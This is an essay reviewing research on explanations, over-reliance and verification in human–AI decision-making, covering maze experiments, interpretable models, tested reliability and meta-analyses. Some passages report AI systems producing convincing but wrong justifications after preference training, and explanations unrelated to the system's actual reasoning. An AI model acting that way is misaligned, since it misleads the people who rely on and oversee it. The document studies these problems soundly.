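The best reply to the charge of circularity is to vary how hard the AI's answer is to check in an experiment and predict the result in advance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people and preregistered their hypotheses for all but the third.

Vasconcelos and colleagues started from earlier experiments in which explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance. They suggested that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain, whereas some researchers had blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much work as making the estimate, so participants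 had little reason to check it.

In the new studies, crowd workers chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw an explanation showing the AI's suggested path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether people saw a drawn path | 340 | The path reduced over-reliance in 50 × 50 mazes, with no clear effect in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes |
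| Path drawn on the maze, or written out as "left, up, right" | 340, half of them from the first study | Less over-reliance with the drawn path in 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 mazes |
| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286, of whom 31 were new | No over-reliance among 15 people who saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
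| Pay that people would give up to have the explanation | 76 | People gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path than for a written one |

The comparison between drawn and written paths is the most telling because both contain the same information and differ mainly in how much work they take to check. The written paths did no better than giving people the AI's answer alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the drawn path to help in the medium mazes too, but it did not, and they suggest that those mazes may not have been hard enough. They had also expected the path's effect in the hard mazes to depend on how inclined people were to take on demanding mental work, but found no clear evidence that it did.

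It is hard to see how the blue path would work outside an experiment, even though it seems to eliminate over-reliance. The researchers knew where the AI had gone wrong and used that knowledge to colour the path. A system that could detect its own illegal move would do better not to suggest it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that their explanations were perfect by design, the stakes were low, and the participants were mostly crowd workers. None of the studies tested a wrong answer accompanied by a path that looked legal.

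A simple rule shows how the costs and benefits fit together. It is an illustration and does not come from Vasconcelos and colleagues. An operator should check when

cost of checking < believed chance of error × loss from accepting an error

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the advice is wrong, and accepting wrong advice would cost $100. The expected loss from accepting the advice unchecked is $10, so a check that costs $15 isn't worth making. If a better explanation cuts the cost of the check to $5, the check becomes worthwhile.

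Suppose the explanation is so fluent that the operator thinks the chance of error is only 2%. The expected loss then appears to be 2, which is less than the 5 that a check costs, so the operator stops checking. If the real chance is still 10%, the operator now loses an average of 10 per case instead of spending 5. An explanation can therefore make checking easier but also less likely. If the system really is wrong only 2% of the time, then under the rule the operator should accept its advice unchecked.

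The rule assumes that a check finds every error. A check might miss some, for example because the operator can check the arithmetic but not the speed data. If it finds only 40% of errors, a check that takes 5 units of effort saves only 4 on average, and the operator should put that effort elsewhere.

Zhu and colleagues found signs that training a model to give the kinds of answer people prefer can hide its mistakes. They tested one small model, Tulu3.1-8B, on school arithmetic problems at several stages of training. Some of its wrong answers had fooled raters who saw no justification. After the model had trained on example answers, its justifications let the raters catch 71.7% of these. After the later preference training, they caught only 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues think this later training made wrong answers more convincing. The raters were language models, so this is only indirect evidence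 about human operators.

Better models did not solve the problem, as the most accurate of the seven compared tended to have some of the least verifiable justifications. Rewording the justifications didn't help either. Adding information from outside the original justification did help, such as inconsistencies between several attempts at the same mathematics problem, or the results of an external fact-check. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, since the reader needs something to compare the answer with.

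### Following the steps of a model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations of opaque models, but her remedy, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), is for developers to build models whose reasoning people can follow directly. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misrepresents the original in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. Even when the predictions match, the second model may use different inputs, such as a defendant's race where the original uses age and criminal record.

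Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs and its workings are a trade secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, and consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
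- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

A judge can apply these rules in seconds and notice if a clerk has entered the wrong age. Such mistakes are more likely on a long form. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three. A judge can also see what the model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this.

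However, checking the steps is different from checking the answer. For a 19-year-old man, the judge can confirm that the first rule applies and that the model has followed it correctly, but can't tell from this whether he will be arrested. With the maze, by contrast, a person can confirm the answer without knowing how the AI found it.

Rudin's approach of using readable models is most useful for anticipating mistakes and deciding when to rely on a system at all. If the runway system's only rule were "delay the second aircraft of a close pair by 30 seconds", a controller who could read it would know immediately that it would fail when the required gap was 120 seconds. A controller who instead checked each piece of advice by subtraction would discover this only when such a case came up.

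Rudin argues that interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements in a table, contrary to the usual objection. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. She accepts that some high-stakes applications may need an opaque model, but had not come across one. Her strongest evidence doesn't cover systems that read scans or write text, and she acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

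Rudin suggests a possible rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the rule so that whoever deploys the model bears the burden of proof, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, qualify for such decisions. Such a rule would help a judge who wants to know how a risk score was produced, but it would not give the judge a way to verify the prediction.

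### Verification by experts instead of explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that we stop explaining opaque models to users after the fact and have experts verify the models' outputs instead, an approach it calls "Interactive AI". Experts would help develop a system, give it continuous feedback, test its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance. Other people could then rely on the outputs because they trust the experts, much as patients take prescribed drugs without understanding the pharmacology.

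Afroogh and colleagues argue that having experts check the explanations wouldn't justify keeping them, because an expert's approval can't make an unfaithful explanation faithful. Such approval would only produce "expert-endorsed misinformation" about how the system works.

This is a good argument against explanations presented as descriptions of a system's reasoning. It doesn't apply to a drawn path or a set of arrival times, which aren't presented that way and which an expert needs to verify a particular output. The comparison with prescriptions also fits patients better than operators. In a control room, the controller is usually the expert, so there may be nobody after them to check the output.

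The proposal uses "verification" to mean both testing a system on many cases before people use it and checking a particular output. Operators need to distinguish the two. A certificate based on thousands of past cases may justify relying on the runway adviser in general, but an operator can't tell from it that the adviser has the wrong speed for aircraft B this afternoon.

The proposal is most persuasive for software agents. When several language models work together and choose their own tools, an explanation written afterwards may not match what they did. Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant records of the agents' actions and software that enforces rules while the agents run. A supervisor could use such a record to check which files an agent had changed, without relying on the agent's account of why it changed them. But this is a position paper, and it does not test whether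 supervisors catch more mistakes this way.

### Tasks with nothing to check

Operators can't verify some answers when they have to act, whatever the explanation. Forecasts are the clearest example. A loan officer can confirm an applicant's income but not whether the applicant will repay, and a judge can't observe an arrest that may happen in two years. Fok and Weld stress that some of this uncertainty is irreducible, because the outcome depends on events that neither the person nor the AI can see.

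Fok and Weld connect this with older psychological research on groups. Laughlin and Adamopoulos distinguished intellective tasks, such as mathematical puzzles, which have an answer that one member can demonstrate to the others, from judgemental tasks, such as aesthetic judgements, which do not. Laughlin and Ellis found that a group could solve an intellective task if one member had the right answer and could demonstrate it. The other members had to know enough to recognise a correct solution. An operator working with an AI needs such knowledge too, because someone who doesn't know that the lines in a maze are walls can't check a path drawn through it.

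Many operational tasks mix demonstrable steps with forecasts. In the runway example, the subtraction is demonstrable, but the arrival times are short-term forecasts that a change in the wind could make wrong. A controller can verify that the advice follows from these forecasts but must still judge how far to trust the forecasts.

The usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the AI turns out to be right, also works poorly for forecasts. Suppose the AI predicts that two borrowers with identical loan applications will repay, but one defaults. By this definition, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although the officer had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI if it can be expected to do better than they would, and not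 otherwise. To apply that standard, the loan officer needs to know how often the AI and loan officers have each been right about similar applicants.

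## The case for trusting tested performance over explanation

The loan officer can learn from tests how often the AI and other loan officers have been right about similar applicants. Some writers on medical and military AI think such evidence is a better basis for trust than any explanation. They argue that if a system has done well in trials, an operator can reasonably act on its opaque conclusions in the kinds of cases the trials covered.

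### Treatments nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London bases the argument on medicine. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it works. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades and are still unsure why it helps. London's argument has four premises:

1. Medical knowledge of causes is so incomplete that the theory behind a treatment is often less reliable than the results of testing it.
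2. Clinicians already depend on treatments and judgements that nobody can fully explain.
3. Tests can show how accurate an opaque AI is at a specific task.
4. A hospital that picks a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will misdiagnose more patients.

He concludes that hospitals should demand evidence that a system is accurate at the task they want it for, and that requiring every system to be explainable could harm patients.

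The history of medicine supports the first premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. This made a harmful practice look sensible until clinical trials showed that the explanation was false.

The fourth premise depends on how much accuracy the hospital gives up. If an opaque system reads 93% of scans correctly and a readable one 90%, the readable one makes 300 more mistakes in every 10,000 scans. Rudin denies that such a gap is usual for data in tables, but her evidence doesn't cover scans. A hospital also can't assume that its clinicians would do better than either system. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their ability at diagnosis and prediction, and underestimate statistical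 methods.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an unchanged algorithm can go out of date. In the paper's example, an algorithm correctly learns that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps overrating the seriousness of cancers in that area. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused harm. The error is hard to notice because a patient who didn't need the operation looks much like one it saved.

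London's answer is to keep testing systems after deployment and to limit each one to the uses its tests support, as regulators do with drugs. He applies this to a neural network, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually send them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could safely wait would endanger them. London replies that the network correctly predicted what happens under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on.

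He is right about that, but a network that handled asthma this way could pass any accuracy test based on past records. To see the danger, somebody had to find out how the network handled asthma and know about the intensive care.

### Explanations for audits, tests for single cases

In 2021, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues argued that explanations can help people study a model in general but not decide about an individual patient, according to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025). Users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single output makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes a related problem that Ghassemi and colleagues call the "interpretability gap", in which people draw overconfident conclusions from explanations that may be unreliable.

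Suppose an AI highlights the kidney on a scan. The radiologist recognises a kidney but has to supply the reason for the highlight herself, because it doesn't show whether the AI responded to the kidney's shape or to something irrelevant in the same place. An auditor with a thousand scans can learn more, for instance by checking whether the highlights stay in the same place when the kidney is somewhere else.

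In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations in audits. She wanted doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population it learned from. She also reported that experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but that it influenced them just as much. Telling doctors to be sceptical may therefore achieve very little.

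If explanations can't reassure an operator about a single case, the obvious alternative is to rely on test results. Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection to explanations applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. In a health record, each input has a clear meaning. If the AI singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician can judge whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction. She may also distrust a prediction if the AI treated a laboratory result she finds worrying as harmless.

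They add that hospitals can have both trials and explanations, and that developers can use explanations to reject implausible models before paying for a trial. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* goes further and claims that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. Only experiments can settle this claim, because it is about how people perform.

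### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that explanations can't be the foundation of trust. Suppose an opaque program classifies skin cancers, and a second program explains that the first relied on the size, shape and colour of a mole. A dermatologist needs a reason to believe the second program. If a third program explains the second, she needs a reason to believe that one too, and so on without end.

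They propose to base trust on reliability instead, an approach called computational reliabilism. If a process gives trustworthy results most of the time, and a physician has good evidence of this, she is justified in believing its next result. In their example, she can believe the chemotherapy dose that an opaque system recommends because the system is reliable at calculating doses. They take four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

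- comparisons of the system's results with known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how the developers built the model
- the record of successes and failures with similar systems
- the judgement of experts.

The endless chain of explanations is a serious problem when one program explains another, but not when people can read the model directly, as with Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, or when they can check the explanation against the world, as with the kind Fok and Weld favour. Durán and Jongsma suggest that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. That assumes interpretable models would be much less capable, which is the point in dispute.

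A physician with good evidence that a system is right 99% of the time is as justified in believing the dose it recommends when that dose is wrong as when it is right. Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief isn't enough to justify an action. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first, and knowing that the algorithm is reliable doesn't settle which group is right.

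Véliz and colleagues, who criticize Durán and Jongsma's position, worry that when an algorithm recommends a course of chemotherapy, its recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, which the patient and physician can't question because it is hidden. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) still defend reliability as an alternative to transparency, and say that developers could add other evidence, such as measures of uncertainty. But they also say that physicians should at least be able to assess whether an output is reasonable, and to understand the input data and its quality. This is a significant concession, because a physician who receives only a dose can't assess the data behind it.

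### What an average leaves out

Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* explains why an operator can be wrong to expect a system with 90% accuracy to be right nine times out of ten on a given day. An object-recognition system might work well in clear weather and fail completely in poor visibility. If it passes all 900 tests in clear weather and fails all 100 in fog, it is 90% accurate overall but useless in fog.

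One remedy is to report accuracy separately for each condition, and London wants developers to look for the conditions in which a system breaks down. But they have to think of the conditions first, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 tests would average less than one per combination.

Detecting rare failures requires a very large number of tests. A system that fails once in every 100 cases on average still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. To be equally confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. However many tests a system has passed, they don't cover a new disease that changes what the scans look like.

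Tests that measure only outcomes can also count luck as success. In another example from Brookings, a system confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one for an airstrike, but that building happens to contain enemy fighters too.

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and a wary operator catches 80% of the mistakes, leaving mistakes in 2% of all cases. A better system is wrong in only 4%, but the operator has relaxed and catches a quarter of the mistakes, leaving 3%. Testing the system alone isn't enough, because in this hypothetical case the better system lets more mistakes through. London's proposal can accommodate this, because he wants trials that compare a system with standard care and measure outcomes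 that matter to patients.

### Agreement between AIs

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, apply the case for trusting opaque advice to military command. Their opening example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, when General Grant planned to leave his supply lines and march deep into enemy territory. General Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect AI to put future commanders in Sherman's position. Their argument has three premises.

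The case for trusting tested performance over explanation rests on three premises. The first is a prediction that advanced AI will be far better than people at some kinds of strategy. The second is that the more inventive its advice is, the harder it will be to understand at the time. For example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts initially dismissed as a mistake but that proved pivotal. The third is that commanders at war won't have time to check whether an explanation is accurate. An AI might give them a comforting story that has little to do with its actual computation, much as parents tell children that Santa Claus brought the presents.

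Hill and Blair conclude that commanders should rely on agreement between several independently developed AIs. They base this on artillery practice, in which guns fire only when separately calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance. If the AIs agree, their recommendation goes to the commander. Otherwise, a human investigates, since the disagreement may reveal bad data or a hidden bias.

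The first premise is harder to establish for war than for Go. A Go program can play an enormous number of games, each with a clear winner. Pfaff thinks tested reliability works reasonably well for systems that identify enemy vehicles, because people can in principle verify the identification. It works less well for plans, because the best available plan may still fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation may still succeed. Vicksburg was also chosen as an example after it was known to have succeeded, and a reckless plan that was going to fail could have looked the same to Sherman.

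The value of agreement between AIs depends on whether they make independent mistakes. If two AIs each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases.

Now suppose half of each system's mistakes have a shared cause, which makes both wrong in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each has to be wrong about 5.26% of the time to reach 10% overall. The share of cases in which both are wrong is then

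0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.0526

or a little over 5%.

| Out of 10,000 cases, rounded | Independent mistakes | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,100 | 8,526 |
| They disagree and a human investigates | 1,800 | 947 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 526 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 5.8% |

When the systems share mistakes, they agree in 91% of cases rather than 82%, but an agreed answer is almost five times as likely to be wrong. A commander could easily take the higher agreement as a sign that they are working well. A third AI hardly helps if the same cause affects it too. All three would be wrong in just over 5% of cases, compared with 0.1% if their mistakes were independent. Adding more AIs affected by the same cause could not bring that figure below 5%.

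Two runway advisers could easily share a mistake. If both receive the same wrong speed for aircraft B, both will recommend the same wrong delay, even if different companies built them using different methods. Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data. Designers could also give the systems separate sensors, then run them on cases with known answers and count how often both are wrong. This test would work for the runway but is much harder for a military campaign, where nobody may ever know the right answer.

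Independent agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. With ten options, two systems whose mistakes are independent and evenly spread over the nine wrong ones will give the same wrong answer in only about 0.1% of cases. A shared cause can still lead both to the same mistake.

Hill and Blair's second premise creates a problem for their proposal. If the best plan is so unusual that people can't understand it, one AI may find it while the others recommend something more conventional. Because the AIs disagree, the plan goes to a human who, by that premise, can't tell whether it is brilliant or foolish. Checking a plan can be easier than finding it, so it might help to ask the other AIs to look for flaws in the plan instead of proposing their own, although they could all miss the same flaw.

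The artillery comparison also leaves out that an observer can see how far the first shell missed, which lets the crew correct its aim. Agreement between AIs involves no such observation, and a general can't repeat a campaign until the result is right.

### From a success rate to one decision

Good tests can show roughly how often a system is right in a certain kind of case, and whether it does better than the people who would otherwise decide. The operator still has to work out what kind of case she is facing. Suppose the runway adviser has been right in 97% of all tests, but in only 17 of 20 when the wind was changing. If the wind is changing now, the second figure is more relevant, but much less certain because it comes from so few tests.

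She also can't tell from a success rate how to use information of her own. If she has just heard that a headwind will delay B by 20 seconds, she needs to know whether the adviser has already allowed for it. Otherwise she might count the delay twice by adjusting the advice, or ignore it by leaving the advice alone. Defenders of tested performance can reasonably answer that a list of the inputs would solve this problem without any account of how the system combined them, but she would then be getting more than an opaque conclusion.

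Strong test results should still make her reluctant to overrule the adviser. Suppose it is right 97% of the time about whether B needs any delay, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Then she should overrule it only when it is probably wrong. The odds of a mistake start at 3 to 97, so whatever makes her doubt the advice has to be more than 32 times as common when the adviser is wrong as when it is right. Vague unease is unlikely to meet that standard. A large difference between B's speed on the radar and the speed the adviser used could easily meet it, but she can notice that difference only if the adviser displays the speed it used.

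## Do explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes?

An operator can sensibly overrule an accurate AI only with a warning sign that is much more common with wrong advice than with right advice. An explanation could provide one if wrong advice tended to come with bad reasons and people noticed them. Researchers have tested this many times, usually with explanations that people read once and can't question. The explanations often make people more willing to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

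### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a weakness in the earlier evidence for explanations: they had improved people's decisions only in experiments where the AI alone outperformed both the person alone and the two together.

In such experiments, people can score higher just by agreeing with the AI more often. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person switches to the AI's answer half the time. Now suppose an explanation raises this to 60%, whether the AI is right or wrong.

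| Questions on which the AI is right | Person's correct answers, switching 50% of the time | Person's correct answers, switching 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 56 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 44 |

In the first row, the person gets six more answers right with the explanation, but she is no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. If the AI were usually the one at fault, the same explanation would lead her to get six fewer right.

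Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. This puts their experiments close to the middle row, because when two equally accurate partners disagree on yes-or-no questions, each is right half the time. Across three datasets, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

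### What the pooled experiments show

A single experiment may owe its result to an unusual task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some of these measured accuracy and others error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted all the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

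*g* ≈ (average score with the AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out individual scores are. The full formula also shrinks the result slightly when the sample is small. If people with an AI average 70%, the AI alone averages 73% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, *g* is about −0.3. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

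On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines opposite results from different tasks. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people's own skill may help them catch the AI's mistakes more than anything the system shows them.

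Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations. Their evidence is too weak to support that suggestion, because they compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these also differed in their tasks and participants. The result would also be the same if explanations helped in some experiments and did harm in others. They suspected that the effect of an explanation might depend on other features of the experiment, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

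Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results because most experiments never measured how well the AI did alone.

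This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. The paper reports no such association for the tougher comparison with the better partner. We would expect this pattern if explanations mainly made people agree more with systems that were better than they were, as in the first row of the table above. There could be other reasons, since the analysis is exploratory and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

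### Finding out who was right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis, which contain 106 experiments. Participants typically had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the papers included any participants who received outcome feedback (the correct answer after each case).

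People can hardly use an explanation as a warning sign until they know what a bad one looks like. Suppose the runway adviser tends to be wrong when its explanation mentions the wind forecast. A controller who sees how each case turns out could notice this after a few bad delays and check more carefully when the forecast comes up again. Without that feedback, she could read hundreds of explanations and still not know which ones to worry about.

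The results fit this idea. *g* again measures how well people with an AI perform compared with either the people or the AI alone, whichever does better. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, according to the statistical model.

| | Results | *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

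With explanations but no feedback, the human-AI pair clearly did worse than the better partner alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero, so the pair may have had no advantage. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations.

The evidence for feedback is limited. The 24 results come from at most 10 papers, and none of the 74 papers describes an experiment that gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the comparison is correlational. Perhaps researchers who gave feedback also chose tasks that people were better at. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for another recorded characteristic of the experiments, and the direction of the results didn't change. But they couldn't adjust for characteristics nobody had recorded, and they say only experiments can settle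 the question.

A newer experiment shows that explanations and feedback are not always enough for people to catch the AI's mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a short table of facts, such as the student's absences and hours of study, and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some got no explanation. Others saw one that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each case, everyone learned whether their answer was right.

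None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People given neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. In a further analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though the timer started only once the whole text was on the screen. Among people who saw only the prediction, 30% scored higher than the AI, compared with 31% of those given neutral explanations and 22.5% and 24% of those given the two persuasive kinds. These differences could be due to chance.

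This doesn't refute Berger and colleagues. Everyone had feedback, so the experiment can't show what difference feedback made. Each person also had only six practice cases and 20 test cases, and would have seen the AI make about six mistakes in those 20, which isn't many to learn from. The task may matter even more, because the explanation could only use facts already in the table, and none of them could confirm that a student had passed.

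Feedback at work is often worse than in these experiments. A loan officer learns whether borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants she rejected would have done so. A controller who delays aircraft B sees it land safely, but can't tell whether it would have landed safely without the delay. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

### Picture puzzles and legal reasoning

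Explanations increase people's acceptance of AI decisions more reliably than they improve accuracy. Whether they also help people find mistakes seems to depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for this.

In one experiment, explanations of an AI's answers made people more confident but no more accurate. The 27 participants solved puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a rationale by a language model or a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced the answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66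 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

The next two experiments compared separate groups of 20 people. One experiment used similar puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers gave each person ten questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's right answers, and how often they found the correct answer when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy is 0.6 times the first figure plus 0.4 times the second.

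| Task and what people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Corrected when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language model's rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: language model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
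| LSAT: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, every group that saw the AI's answers did far better than people working alone, who scored 24.6%. No form of support was significantly better than another. On the LSAT, people who read the language model's rationales accepted right answers and corrected wrong ones more often. They were the only group to score higher than the AI's 60%.

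An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so people can check a rationale against the text. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. However, the experts' rationales were for the same kind of question and helped much less. People can also show that a puzzle's answer is correct once somebody has stated the pattern. Perhaps people who can solve only a quarter of the puzzles alone are too unsure of them to recognise a wrong pattern, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this.

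The figures also warrant caution. The groups were small, and on the puzzles the rationales and the probabilities came from different AI systems, so the groups may have faced different mistakes. The paper also prints identical test statistics for correction of errors and for accuracy on the LSAT, which suggests a copying error. The difference in correction is less certain than the difference in accuracy, because separate comparisons between the groups support the latter.

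The AI's accuracy of 60% makes people look more useful than they would be with a better system. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *q* the share of its right answers that people accept, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that they correct. People improve on the AI only if

(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × (1 − *q*)

The left side is the share of cases in which people correct the AI's mistakes, and the right side is the share in which they reject its correct answers. With the best LSAT rates, *q* = 0.892 and *r* = 0.475, the inequality holds only while the AI is right in less than about 81% of cases. If the AI were right in 95% of cases, people with the same rates would correct its mistakes in 2.4% of cases but reject its correct answers in 10.3%, and their accuracy would be about 87%. People might well accept more answers from a better AI, but a display that helps them catch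 nearly half of its mistakes can still do harm if it also makes them doubt good advice.

Cohen and colleagues calculated how the puzzle group given probabilities would have scored if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and people had judged only the rest. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, mainly because people would have rejected fewer right answers. The calculation used answers people had already given, so the method still needs a proper test.

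### Clinicians and biased advice

Most of these participants were not experts. Clinicians should be better at noticing a bad reason, and Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in 2023. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, reports that they recruited doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician diagnosed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

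Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, the ordinary model made clinicians more accurate, and adding explanations improved their accuracy further. The biased models made them less accurate, and explanations did not significantly help.

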